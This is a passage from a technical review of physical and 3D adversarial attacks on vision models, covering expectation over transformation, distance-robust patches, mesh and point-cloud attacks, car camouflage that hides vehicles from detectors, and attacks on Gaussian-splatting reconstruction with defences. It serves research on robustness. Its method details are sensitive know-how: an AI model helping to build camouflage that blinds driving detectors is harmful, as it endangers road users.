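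Making a perturbation work from more views weakens its effect in each one, and the linear approximation from the previous section shows by how much. Suppose there are k views, and the gradients of the loss with respect to the print are equally long and mutually perpendicular. An attacker who targets one view can align the whole perturbation with that view's gradient. The best compromise for all k views achieves 1/√k of that effect in each. With 16 such views, the attack is a quarter as strong in each view, unless the perturbation is made four times as large. The reduction is smaller for nearby views, which usually have similar gradients, and larger for views whose gradients oppose each other.

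Athalye and colleagues state that, as a general rule, a wider range of transformations requires a larger perturbation. Their measurements are consistent with this, although the comparison isn't clean because the objects and images differ. For flat images under moderate rotation and rescaling, they achieved the chosen wrong label in 96.4% of random views. For ten 3D models, each with 20 target classes and rendered from any side, the average was 83.4%, and the visible difference per pixel was about a hundred times as large. No perturbation works if the transformation replaces every pixel with a random value, because the attacker's changes never reach the model.

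The 3D-printed turtle showed that the method also works outside the computer. In 2017, labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* claimed that such objects fool networks from any viewpoint, which is somewhat overstated. The classifier did not always label the turtle a rifle. It labelled a baseball designed to pass for an espresso as an espresso in only 59 of 100 photographs, gave it some other wrong label in 31, and recognised it as a baseball in 10.

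The turtle only partly refutes the claim it was aimed at. In the optimisation, the object could turn in any direction, but its distance from the camera varied only between 2.5 and 3.0 units. The turtle therefore answers the objection about angles much better than the one about distance, on which Lu and colleagues had based most of their case. It also fooled a classifier, whereas a car needs a detector. By December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) had themselves made examples, including some physical objects, that fooled two standard detectors across video sequences, but they needed large perturbations (*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*).

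### Why distance is still difficult

EOT is now a standard part of patch design, but patches still weaken with distance. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the average precision (a summary score of accuracy) of a detector under attack rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 m. *AngleRoCL* (2025) trained patches to work from many angles but at one fixed distance, and their success rate fell by about 4 percentage points, to 87%, when the camera was farther away.

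Other patches work better from farther away. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), a patch worn by a person was more effective at 1 to 1.5 m than at half a metre. In the *AdvSerial* walks, which covered 5 to 30 m, the detectors' confidence kept falling with distance under attack, but in good light it remained stable without the attack. The explanation offered is that the person shrinks along with the pattern. A distant pedestrian gives the detector little evidence, so even a weakened pattern may suppress the detection. The projection formula describes only how the pattern weakens with distance, but whether the attack fails also depends on how quickly the detector loses evidence of the person.

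It is hard to make one attack work at all distances. Cheng and colleagues found that short and long distances required different coarse patterns, so improving the attack at one range weakened it at the other. To avoid this, they optimised the overall pattern for long distances and the fine texture for short ones, where a camera can still resolve it.

### Mapping where a patch works

A success rate at three distances says little about the positions in between, and repeating an experiment for hundreds of camera positions takes a lot of work. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, moved the experiment into a reconstructed copy of a real scene. They call the set of conditions under which a fixed patch succeeds its operational envelope:

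E = {θ : the attack succeeds on R(S', θ)}

Here θ covers the camera's position, direction and zoom, and also where the object appears in the picture.

AdvScene starts with photographs of a clean scene and fits a 3D Gaussian splatting model to them, which represents the scene as coloured blobs. An existing attack method then produces a patch for one photograph, the anchor view. Placing this patch in the 3D scene is hard because many arrangements of blobs look right from the anchor view, including a layer floating in front of the object. AdvScene recolours the blobs already on the object's surface without moving them and adds smaller ones for the fine detail. It keeps the new blobs close to a plane fitted to the surface and penalises changes outside the patch in other views. After that, the patch stays fixed and only the camera moves.

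To check the renderings against reality, Yuan and Zhang used seven scenes, each with one object: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They printed the patches, attached them to the objects and took about 305 pictures per scene. For each photograph of a patched object they rendered the reconstructed scene from the same camera position. They also tested the usual shortcut, which warps the flat patch to suit the view and pastes it onto a clean rendering. The attack was targeted, and the classifier was the one for which they had made the patches, so only the crossing between views could weaken it. These are the success rates:

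| Distance | Angle | Photographs | AdvScene | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 m | under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| 3 m or more | under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
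| 3 m or more | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| all | all | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

In the third row, which covers close range and a steep angle, the real patch almost never worked, but the flat overlay predicted success in about 60% of cases. Yuan and Zhang attribute this gap to the overlay keeping a front-facing appearance that a real patch loses. Evaluating an attack with flat overlays can therefore greatly overstate the danger of the real patch.

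The reported overall agreement with the photographs is 99.30% for AdvScene and 93.54% for the overlay. Agreement is 100% minus the difference between the two overall success rates, so it doesn't show that the same pictures succeeded in both, and errors in different rows can cancel out. Averaging the agreement across the eight rows gives about 94% for AdvScene and 81% for the overlay. By this measure, AdvScene is less accurate than the overall figure indicates, but its lead over the overlay is larger.

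Beyond 3 m, the overlay became the more accurate predictor of the real success rate. It underestimated the rate, while AdvScene overestimated it by about 15 to 17 percentage points. Yuan and Zhang suspect that errors in reconstruction and camera position matter more when the object covers few pixels, and they restricted their later conclusions to short and medium distances. In the photographs, the success rate didn't fall steadily as the angle increased. Between 1 and 3 m, the patches worked best at 45 degrees or more, possibly because those photographs had a different mix of objects or camera positions.

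For the larger study, they used 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects filmed from many sides, and 28 scenes with traffic signs from Waymo's driving recordings. They rendered 2,457 views of each scene. When any wrong label or a missed detection counted as a successful attack, they subtracted the model's error rate without the patch, since a model also makes mistakes on difficult views of a clean object.

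In the CO3D scenes, targeted attacks worked best near the anchor view and became much less successful as the camera moved sideways, up or down, closer or farther away. Rolling the camera about its line of sight mattered less, because the patch keeps its size and shape in the picture. Attacks that needed only a wrong label or a missed detection worked over a wider range of views. In the driving scenes, the range of views over which attacks worked was lopsided. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, and the anchor view was already oblique, so only one direction of movement made the sign harder to see. Two detectors also differed in which views they were vulnerable from, even when tested on the same views.

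Yuan and Zhang tested flat, printable patches in mostly static scenes, but not textures covering a whole 3D object. They did not vary weather, shadows or motion blur, and they attacked single camera-based models, not complete driving systems.

Larger patches succeeded more often but failed at similar distances and angles, and round and square patches performed about the same. EOT had by far the largest effect on the range of distances and angles at which a patch worked. Without it, patches almost never succeeded away from the anchor view, and weak EOT helped only slightly. Strong EOT widened the range considerably, but even stronger EOT brought no consistent gain, as one would expect if optimizing for each additional view weakens the attack from the others.

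The type of transformation mattered as much as its strength. Patches trained on geometric changes alone worked nearly as well across angles as patches trained on all the transformations. Patches trained only on blur, noise and compression, or only on reduced camera resolution, rarely worked at all. Penalties for unprintable colours and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels had only small effects on the envelope. Smoothness can help a pattern survive averaging, as in the patches of Bagley and colleagues, but it doesn't make the pattern robust to the change of shape at a new angle.

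## Does optimising on the 3D object itself solve the problem?

Optimising on the 3D object itself solves much of the viewpoint problem but leaves the others largely in place. An attacker who alters an object's surface and tests it from many sides while optimising can produce an attack that keeps working as the camera moves. The same object may still fail to fool a classifier the attacker didn't have, and the attack can weaken when the object goes through another renderer, a printer or a scanner. These losses vary a lot between experiments, and some of the highest success rates come from fairly easy tests.

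### From the picture back to the surface

Besides computing the picture, a differentiable renderer works out how each pixel would change if part of the scene changed slightly, so the attacker can carry a gradient past the picture to the object. Let s stand for everything the attacker may adjust, such as the colours and positions of a mesh's vertices (the corners of its triangles), Iᵥ for the picture from viewpoint v, and L for a loss that falls as the attack improves. With k viewpoints, the gradient for the object is

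∇ₛL = (1/k) · Σᵥ (∂Iᵥ/∂s)ᵀ ∇L(Iᵥ)

The last factor is the same pixel gradient that an attack on a flat image uses. The factor before it passes that gradient to the parts of the object that appear in the picture.

Suppose one spot on a toy turtle's shell contributes to a pixel in each of three views, with a weight of 0.5 from the left, 0.2 from above and 0.9 from behind. More red at that pixel would help the attack by 4 units from the left, but harm it by 1 unit from above and 3 from behind. The weighted sum is 0.5 · 4 − 0.2 · 1 − 0.9 · 3 = −0.9, so the attacker makes the spot slightly less red, which weakens the attack from the left and strengthens it in the other two views. This is the same averaging that EOT does. The views stay consistent without an extra rule because they all show the same surface.

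Moving a vertex changes the rendered image mainly by tilting the surrounding triangles, which alters their brightness. In *MeshAdv*, the largest displacements appeared at edges and other strongly curved areas near the camera, where a small shift changes the shading most.

To provide these gradients, a differentiable renderer relies on simplifying assumptions about materials, lighting and the way light bounces between surfaces, and an attack can come to depend on those assumptions. Zeng and colleagues also tried Blender, an ordinary renderer that supplies no gradients. They estimated the gradient for each parameter by rendering the scene twice, once with the parameter slightly raised and once with it slightly lowered. This is workable for a dozen parameters, but a whole texture has far too many.

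### How much freedom one surface leaves

A hundred colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels contain about 15 million values, and an attacker who could edit the pictures separately could set all of them. If the pictures are instead rendered from a mesh with 10,000 vertices, each with three colour values and three coordinates, the attacker can set only 60,000 values, about 250 times fewer, and must use the same values for all hundred pictures.

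For a single picture, though, pixel attacks may have plenty of physical counterparts. Zeng and colleagues point out that a pixel attack on one rendered picture amounts to repainting the surface pixel by pixel. Their search for physical counterparts did not include this kind of repainting. The closest scenes they found kept AlexNet's wrong label for only 8 of the 233 pictures, and in most of the other cases the classifier went back to the correct label. Paint could probably have reproduced nearly all of the remaining 225 attacks for one camera in one position.

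Zeng and colleagues' Blender experiment shows how much less often attacks succeed when they can change very few parameters. The attacker controlled only 14 numbers, which described the lights and the object's colour, position and rotation. With AlexNet, attacks using these parameters succeeded on 14 of 102 pictures, compared with 99 for pixel attacks. With ResNet-34, they succeeded on 6, compared with all 102 for pixel attacks. The search stopped after a few hundred steps, and the researchers expect that a better optimiser would find more successful attacks.

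*MeshAdv* let the attacker change a whole mesh and got very different results. The experiment used uniformly coloured objects from seven classes, each under 72 combinations of camera and lighting, and tried to get objects from every class labelled as each of the other six. With the camera and lights fixed, changing only the shape or only the colour produced the chosen label at least 98.6% of the time, even for the hardest target class. People saw the pictures for two seconds and then had to choose between the true class and the attacker's. They picked the true one in 99.3% of trials.

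Success fell once the camera moved. The researchers optimised shapes for 5, 10 or 15 views and tested them on 20 new views from the same range. With 5 training views, the targeted success rate was 67% when the camera stayed within a 15-degree arc and 28% when the arc was 60 degrees. With 15 training views, the rates were 79% and 48%. Some of the loss therefore came from too few training views, which an attacker can fix with more computing time. The rest may arise because one shape has to work from many angles. Even the 60-degree arc covers only a sixth of the way round an object. Changing the turtle's colours worked much better, even from all sides, though its designers allowed a far more visible change.

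### Models and renderers the attacker did not have

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, looked at what happens when such an object meets a different classifier. They took 100 objects from 30 everyday categories, chose a wrong label for each, and rendered every altered object from 100 random viewpoints. As a baseline they extended the *MeshAdv* approach so that it changed vertex colours and positions together. Their own method, TT3D, is in the other rows of this table of success rates:

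| Method | Classifier used to make the attack | Success on that classifier | Success on ten others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mesh changes | ResNet-101 | 99.9% | 0.8–8.7% |
| TT3D | ResNet-101 | 89.0% | 51.5–89.1% |
| Direct mesh changes | DenseNet-121 | 99.1% | 1.1–3.9% |
| TT3D | DenseNet-121 | 96.7% | 36.5–71.0% |

The baseline rows separate the effect of changing the view from the effect of changing the model. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time from random viewpoints, so the optimisation had practically removed the view dependence. But on another classifier, the same objects almost never produced the chosen label from the same kind of viewpoints.

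TT3D fits a radiance field to a handful of photographs. This field uses a grid to store features for each region of space and a small neural network to turn them into colours. After extracting a mesh, the attacker adjusts the grid, the network and the vertex positions, but not individual vertex colours. Changing one grid or network parameter recolours many points together, so the attack tends to produce broad patterns with some resemblance to real textures, whereas the direct method produced something closer to noise. Huang and colleagues credit the better transfer to less overfitting. This fits the earlier finding that strongly regularised surrogates make better attacks. It also means that limiting the possible changes can strengthen an attack on an unknown model, even though it weakens an attack on a known one.

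The comparison does favour TT3D, because Huang and colleagues put no limit on the baseline's colour changes, expressly to bring out its weaknesses. A baseline with some penalty for roughness might have transferred better. TT3D's transfer also depends on how visible the changes are allowed to be. With a weak penalty on visible differences, most classifiers gave the chosen label more than 80% of the time, and with a strong one the lowest rate was a little above 30%. Most of the effect came from colour. Shape changes alone, if they had to look natural, hardly ever produced a chosen label, in contrast to the near-perfect results of *MeshAdv* under a fixed camera.

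Changing the renderer lowers the success rate further. Huang and colleagues took the objects they had optimised against ResNet-101 and rendered them in two other 3D programs, Blender and MeshLab. Success against ResNet-101 fell from 89% with the original renderer to 84% in Blender and 61% in MeshLab. The average across ten other classifiers fell from 65% to about 48% in both programs. The paper describes this as no significant degradation, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

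*MeshAdv* had already run into the same problem. When its altered shapes were rendered in Mitsuba, a slower and more realistic renderer, with the same camera and lighting, the classifier still mislabelled about 60% of them, with averages from 32% to 83% depending on the target class. Some of these may be ordinary mistakes, since a classifier that labels every clean image from one renderer correctly may still mislabel clean images from another. The classifier rarely gave the target label. A partial fix was to estimate the camera and lighting of the Mitsuba scene first, then optimise the shape under small random variations of that estimate. This made the classifier label an airliner rendered in Mitsuba a "hammerhead", but the method was shown only on single scenes, with no success rate.

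Huang and colleagues also tested their objects on other tasks. A detector that searches for whatever a text prompt names found the attacker's label in 76.94% of pictures, and a captioning model included it in its captions for 32.33%. Every picture had a plain white background, so there were no surroundings that conflicted with the wrong label. The paper also doesn't report how often the detector would find a "stove" in an unaltered loaf of bread shown alone, which makes the detection figure hard to interpret.

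The physical test used 20 printed objects, ten for each surrogate (the classifier used to make the attack), and filmed them with a phone that circled each object in front of three different backgrounds. The surrogates gave the attacker's chosen label in 76% to 92% of frames. Averaged over the ten other classifiers and the three backgrounds, the rates were 52% for the ResNet-101 objects and 38% for the DenseNet-121 objects, about 13 points below the averages in the original renderer. The drop is moderate, but each average comes from only ten objects, and the 200 frames from one slow circle around an object are far from independent.

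### Shapes for point-cloud models

Changing colour does not affect most point-cloud classifiers, so the attacker has to change the shape. Early attacks moved the points directly. To use the altered points in a physical attack, someone has to reconstruct a surface from them, print the object and measure it again, and these steps remove most of the attack's effect. *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that small shifts of the points produce a rough, noisy surface. When researchers sampled new points from such surfaces, two earlier attacks produced the chosen label for only 4% to 20% of objects.

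Their alternative, Mesh Attack, moves the vertices of a mesh and samples the points from it. A sampled point p inside a triangle with corners v₁, v₂ and v₃ is

p = λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + λ₃v₃, with λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ = 1

Each corner receives a share of the classifier's gradient at p in proportion to its λ. Sampling thus plays the role that rendering plays in an attack on images. In digital tests, with no printing, the attack produced the chosen label for 90% of objects on PointNet, 98% on PointNet++ and 59% on DGCNN, three widely used point-cloud classifiers.

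The altered points all lie on a continuous surface, which also makes them harder to filter out. One common defence removes points that are unusually far from their neighbours. Against an attack on individual points, it raised PointNet's accuracy from zero to 83%, but against Mesh Attack only from 4% to 6%. IF-Defense, a stronger defence that restores the shape of the point cloud, raised accuracy to 66%.

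Zhang and colleagues needed large deformations for this. In a test on PointNet, the success rate was 5.5% when vertices could move by up to 0.02 and 85% when they could move by up to 0.1. If they scaled the objects to fit a sphere of radius 1, as is usual, 0.1 is a twentieth of the sphere's diameter. The success rate was also lower for finer meshes, falling from 96% with 2,000 triangles to 47% with 32,000, so the optimiser evidently couldn't make good use of the extra vertices.

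The large deformations also make the most striking transfer result harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tested their meshes on MeshNet, a classifier that takes meshes as input and was not used in the attack, and its accuracy fell from 92% to between 25% and 31%. Some of this drop is presumably real transfer, but some could occur because a badly deformed chair is harder for any model to recognise.

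For their physical test, they printed and scanned 15 objects picked from those that had already fooled PointNet in simulation, and 12 still fooled it. The 80% is therefore the share of working attacks that survived printing and scanning. It can't be compared with a success rate for objects that weren't selected this way.

Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tried to get rid of the distortions. An isometric change bends a surface without stretching it, as when a sheet of paper becomes a tube, and they wanted changes close to this. Lengths are awkward to control directly, so they penalised changes in Gaussian curvature, which they computed at each vertex as

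K = (2π − sum of the angles around the vertex) / area around the vertex

On a flat piece of mesh, the angles add up to 2π and K is zero. The paper proves that surfaces with similar curvature are nearly isometric, but the guarantee is weak because its definition sets no limit on the constant that multiplies the permitted error. For example, stretching a flat sheet can double every length on it while leaving the curvature zero everywhere. In practice the penalty worked, and the objects look much smoother than those from Mesh Attack. They were also more successful, producing the chosen label in 98% of cases on PointNet and 84% on DGCNN.

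The other change was in how the transformations were chosen. EOT samples them at random, so rare but damaging ones may have little influence on the result. Miao and colleagues instead searched during the optimisation for the rotations that weakened the attack most, and improved the shape against those. Under rotation, this raised success from 76% to 82.5% on PointNet and from 74% to 84% on PointNet++. They then printed and scanned 50 objects made with each method, and PointNet gave the chosen label for 80% of the worst-case objects and 72% of the EOT objects. Printing and scanning therefore lowered success by only about 2 to 4 points, far less than in the colour experiments, probably partly because the scan records shape and not colour, so errors in printed colour don't matter. But PointNet was also the model they had attacked, and a scan measures a small object much better than a car's lidar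 measures something across the road.

### Textures for cars

Much of the recent work on adversarial textures, which researchers in this area call camouflage, has targeted cars. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which builds a scene from small blobs, to render the car more realistically than earlier simulations did. In the standard method, each blob's colour depends on the viewing direction, so that the scene can imitate reflections and highlights. Optimisation can therefore break the rule that one surface must serve every view, by giving the same patch of a car door one colour from the front and another from the side. The attack works in simulation, but no ordinary paint can reproduce it. *R-PGA* solves this by separating the surface's own colour from the light that falls on it and changing only the surface colour. This separation also makes it possible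 to vary the lighting during optimisation.

They found, too, that some views are hard for everyone. Textures from three earlier methods, all based on EOT, failed at similar camera angles, which they attribute to the shape of the car and to the parts without camouflage. An average over all views can look good while these failures remain. Their method keeps a running score of the loss for every combination of angle, distance and lighting, and picks combination i with a probability proportional to exp(sᵢ/τ), where sᵢ is its score and τ sets how strongly the hard cases dominate. This comes close to minimising

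τ · log Σᵢ exp(Lᵢ/τ)

which is a smooth stand-in for the largest loss. (The paper claims exact equivalence, but that would require the scores to equal the current losses, and a running average lags behind them.) The aim is the same as in the worst-case search of Miao and colleagues, without a separate search at every step.

The main test used 4,320 pictures per method from CARLA, a driving simulator, with six kinds of weather and distances from 5 to 20 m. Lou and colleagues optimised the texture against a single detector, Yolo-V3. These are the average precision scores, where a detection counts if its box overlaps the correct one by at least half:

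| Detector | Unaltered car | R-PGA texture |
|---|---|---|
| Yolo-V3 (attacked) | 52.5% | 2.3% |
| YoloX | 74.0% | 3.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 57.1% | 2.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 62.7% | 5.7% |
| Deformable-DETR | 58.8% | 2.1% |
| PVT | 73.1% | 25.2% |
| DINO | 89.9% | 74.2% |
| GLIP | 93.9% | 67.5% |

The camouflage transfers very well to unknown detectors in the first five rows, but much less well in the last two. The reported average over the first six detectors was 6.8%, compared with 13.3% for the best earlier method and 47.6% for one from 2022, though Lou and colleagues ran all of these comparisons themselves. DINO and GLIP, the detectors in the last two rows, which the paper calls vision foundation models, found unaltered cars far more reliably than the other detectors and still found most of the camouflaged ones.

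The training data may explain this. The first six detectors were all trained on COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so they may well share fragile features with the detector under attack, as Ilyas and colleagues would predict. Lou and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and DINO and GLIP may simply be better detectors. Either way, a texture that works from nearly every side can still have little effect on a model that differs enough from the surrogate, and an attacker would have to worry about the newer models.

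Lou and colleagues also printed the patterns as stickers for a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5. They report an average precision about 6 points lower than with the best earlier method, a margin similar to the one in the simulator. The model car tests printed colours under real light, but it is very different from a painted, full-sized car in traffic.

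## What is left of image perturbations when many views are merged into one 3D reconstruction?

An attacker who can tamper only with photographs, not with the object itself, is in a weak position if software merges the photographs into one 3D scene before any classifier or detector receives a picture. This is a realistic situation, since companies such as Polycam and KIRI build 3D captures from pictures that their customers upload. (AdvScene also relied on a reconstructed scene, but only to measure finished patches.)

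Merging the views removes most of a perturbation that differs from one photograph to the next. It removes much less when the attacker coordinates the perturbations across photographs, when there are only a few photographs, or when the scene format lets a surface change colour with the viewing angle.

### Fitting one scene to many photographs

Software fits radiance fields and splatting scenes in much the same way. It renders the current scene from one camera's position, compares the result with the photograph taken there, and adjusts the scene to reduce the difference. It repeats this with other cameras, usually for tens of thousands of steps. In a radiance field, it mainly adjusts the network's weights, while in a splatting scene it adjusts each blob's position, size, rotation, opacity and colour.

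To compute one pixel, the splatting renderer sorts the blobs by distance and blends them from front to back:

pixel = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour of blob i and αᵢ its opacity at that pixel. The remaining factors give the share of light that the blobs in front let through. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Poison-Splat*, write the quantity that the fitting minimises as

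Σₖ [(1 − λ) · L1ₖ + λ · D-SSIMₖ]

where L1ₖ is the absolute difference between rendering and photograph k, D-SSIMₖ measures how much their local patterns differ, and λ balances the two. The number of blobs isn't fixed. The algorithm adds some where the error still pulls hard on the positions of existing ones, and deletes those that have become almost transparent.

### What averaging removes

Suppose K photographs show the same spot on a wall, whose true colour value is c. In photograph k, the attacker has shifted this value by eₖ, which is either +ε or −ε. If the scene can store only one colour ĉ for the spot, and the software chooses it by least squares, it minimises

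Σₖ (c + eₖ − ĉ)²

The minimum is at the average, ĉ = c + (1/K) Σₖ eₖ. If the shifts are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum has a typical size of ε√K, so the error left in the scene is about ε/√K. A perturbation of 8/255 in each of 100 photographs leaves an error of about 0.8/255, which is less than one brightness level.

Even this overstates how much of the attack survives. The attacker computed eₖ for camera k, but its weight in the average is only 1/K, so it contributes just 0.08/255 here. The rest of the error comes from shifts meant for other cameras, which are little more than random noise in camera k's view.

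An attacker can preserve much more of the effect by coordinating the perturbations across photographs. In the earlier case of one print seen from k unrelated views, the best compromise kept 1/√k of the full effect in each view. If the attacker puts that same compromise into every photograph, averaging them doesn't weaken it further. With 100 views, the attacker keeps 10% of the full effect, compared with 1% without coordination.

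Real fitting uses absolute differences instead of least squares, and the single value that minimises them is the median, not the mean. If the shifts are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the median is also off by about ε/√K. If every shift is exactly ±ε, as after a one-step sign attack, the median takes the more common sign and a full ε can survive. With 100 views, though, that sign matches the shift in a given view only about 54% of the time. This calculation is only a rough guide, because blobs cover several pixels and the D-SSIM term also affects them. *DefenseSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical result as blur, with the blobs tending towards an average of the views' colours where the views disagree.

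Splatting scenes usually let a blob's colour vary with the viewing direction, and describe the variation with spherical harmonics, a set of smooth functions of direction. Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ComplicitSplat*, give nine coefficients per colour channel as typical. A least-squares fit with p coefficients leaves a typical error of ε√(p/K) at the K cameras, and once K is no larger than p it can usually reproduce every altered colour exactly. For a perturbation of 8/255, this gives the following errors, in units of 1/255:

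| Photographs showing the spot | One fixed colour | Nine coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| 9 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| 33 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Only the photographs that show the spot matter, and when the camera circles an object, these may be a third of the total. Extra blobs can give the attacker even more freedom, because the other photographs don't constrain a blob that only one camera can see. Hull and colleagues describe an attack called StealthAttack that places blobs in nearly empty regions for this purpose.

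### Noise aimed at a classifier

Zeybey, Ergezer and Nguyen (2024), in *Gaussian Splatting Under Attack*, tested the uncoordinated case on a classifier. They took one scene from each of eight classes in CO3D, a dataset of filmed everyday objects, and kept every fifth image, or 41 per scene. They perturbed these images with an iterative gradient-sign method, fitted a Gaussian splatting scene to each set, and classified renderings of the result with CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

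Averaging 41 independent perturbations with fixed colours would leave about a sixth of their original size. But these perturbations are unlikely to be independent, because they all target the same classifier and the same object, and neighbouring pictures look alike. Their gradients should therefore partly agree, and whatever they share will survive the averaging. Qiao and colleagues describe the attack as carrying adversarial noise into the splats, though they consider it less disruptive than Poison-Splat. NeRFail, which Hull and colleagues cite, did something similar to radiance fields, and the reconstructions could mislead image classifiers. Averaging therefore weakens this kind of attack without reliably stopping it. The CLIP experiment favours the attacker, since the perturbations were made for the same model that classified the renderings.

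### Making the photographs agree

Poison-Splat shows the value of coordination most clearly, although its goal is to make the reconstruction take more memory and time, not to cause misclassification. The fitting adds blobs where surfaces have a lot of fine texture, and more blobs need more memory and time. The attacker therefore increases the total variation of the photographs, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels.

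When Lu and colleagues roughened each photograph separately, the attack was much less effective. The added textures were inconsistent across photographs, so the fitting couldn't settle on fine detail and added fewer blobs. They solved this by having the attacker build a separate splatting scene as a proxy. At each step, they rendered the proxy from one camera, roughened that picture within the budget, and adjusted the proxy to match. The next picture then started from a scene that already contained some of the new texture, so the photographs gradually came to show the same false detail.

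With a budget of 16/255, the attack raised the number of blobs needed for a scene called "room" from 1.5 to 7.1 million, peak memory from 12 to 46 GB and fitting time from 25 to 48 minutes. Other scenes changed much less, with "Courthouse" needing 21% more blobs and "Palace" slightly fewer. At the usual budget of 8/255, two of the eight real scenes tested from one data set also needed fewer blobs than without the attack. Even a coordinated attack may need a fairly large budget to have much effect.

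Lu and colleagues also varied the share of altered photographs, picking them at random. These are the numbers of blobs in two of the four scenes, in millions:

| Photographs altered | Room | Ship |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.51 | 0.27 |
| 20% | 1.52 | 0.32 |
| 40% | 1.94 | 0.47 |
| 60% | 3.59 | 0.72 |
| 80% | 5.50 | 0.92 |
| 100% | 7.13 | 1.07 |

Altering 40% of the photographs produced only 8% of the full increase in blobs in the room, 25% in the ship, and 5% and 10% in the other two scenes. If the fitting behaved like a plain average and the number of blobs rose in proportion, the figure would be 40%. The shortfall could arise because the fitting behaves more like a median, which ignores a minority, or because the error must pass a threshold before the algorithm adds a blob. Either way, an attacker who controls a minority of the photographs achieves little. Lu and colleagues consider full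 control realistic because one user normally uploads all the pictures of a scene.

The altered photographs also worked on two other splatting programs that the attack had not used. In Scaffold-GS, which organises its blobs differently, the number of blobs for a toy scene rose fivefold, though memory use rose only 1.6-fold. In Mip-Splatting, one scene used up the graphics card's 80 GB of memory, but the unaltered photographs of that scene had already used nearly all of it. This transfer makes sense because any program that adapts its detail to the photographs has to represent texture that is consistent across them.

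A coordinated perturbation may not also preserve a classifier's wrong answer, because a wrong label depends on a more specific pattern than rough texture, which can increase memory use in almost any form. Fitting the 3D scene also changed some of the false detail. In one real scene, fine textures turned into large blurry patches, and in two real scenes, several reflections disappeared.

### Reconstruction from two pictures

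Averaging offers little protection in feed-forward splatting, a newer approach in which a neural network predicts all the blobs in a single pass. After training on many scenes, the network can work from as few as two photographs. It typically outputs one blob for every pixel of every input picture, so there is no long fitting process to reconcile the pictures. An attacker with access to the network can also use its gradients to decide how to change the pixels, as with a classifier.

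The group behind DefenseSplat attacked three such networks. Qiao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSplat*, gave each network two pictures, perturbed them by at most 8/255 and measured how far the renderings departed from real photographs. They used the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale on which higher is better and a uniform error of 8/255 corresponds to about 30 dB. These are their white-box and transfer results on RE10K, one of their two data sets:

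| Network | Clean pictures | White-box attack | Attacks made on the other two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DepthSplat | 21.1 dB | 6.8 dB | 20.1–20.3 dB |
| NoPoSplat | 22.5 dB | 8.8 dB | 22.0–22.4 dB |
| AnySplat | 18.9 dB | 10.2 dB | 17.9–18.2 dB |

A PSNR of 6.8 dB corresponds to a typical error of roughly 116 brightness levels, more than fourteen times the size of the perturbation. The network must therefore amplify the perturbation, whereas ordinary fitting mostly dilutes it. NoPoSplat and AnySplat estimate the camera positions themselves, so they can also fail by rendering the scene from the wrong place.

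In the transfer tests, PSNR fell by no more than about 1.1 dB, but the transferred attacks still caused between 18% and 49% of the white-box damage as measured by LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference. Some of this may be the added noise reappearing in the renderings, but the networks weren't immune, so Qiao and colleagues go a little too far in calling such attacks infeasible.

Because transfer was weak, the researchers developed two black-box attacks that only send pictures to the network and examine the renderings. To shrink the search, these attacks divide each picture into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and try only the 9 smoothest of the 64 patterns that make up a block. On RE10K, they raised LPIPS from 0.23 to as much as 0.58 for DepthSplat and from 0.17 to as much as 0.55 for NoPoSplat. The white-box attack reached 0.59 and 0.69, respectively.

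The paper calls the attacks query-efficient, but one runs for 10,000 rounds and tests 40 pairs of trial inputs in each, for a total of 800,000 reconstructions per attack. The other needs about half as many. A commercial service would have to allow this many queries, and someone would have to pay for them. The attacks also ruin the scene rather than produce a chosen wrong label, and a robot's operator could presumably notice a scene that has turned almost white or black.

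### Filtering the photographs first

DefenseSplat tries to use disagreement between views to counter attacks. Qiao and colleagues split photographs altered by Poison-Splat into a smooth part and several bands of fine detail, then used matching software to find the same points in neighbouring views. The attack reduced the matches in the fine detail much more than in the smooth part. They conclude that even this coordinated attack adds near-random noise at fine scales, along with smoother false textures that are more consistent across views.

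The defence deletes the fine bands from every photograph before the fitting. The fitting then blurs much of the remaining inconsistency. The defence also penalises long, thin blobs, which consistent false textures tend to produce. On one set of real scenes attacked at 16/255, filtering alone reduced the average number of blobs from 5.9 million to 2.2 million and raised PSNR from 25.2 to 27.3 dB.

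The filter also removes real detail. On clean photographs, PSNR fell from 29.1 to 28.6 dB in those scenes and from 28.1 to 27.2 dB in another set. The paper describes the first drop as only 1.75%, but percentages mean little on a logarithmic scale. The two drops correspond to root-mean-square errors about 6% and 11% larger, which is still a modest loss of quality.

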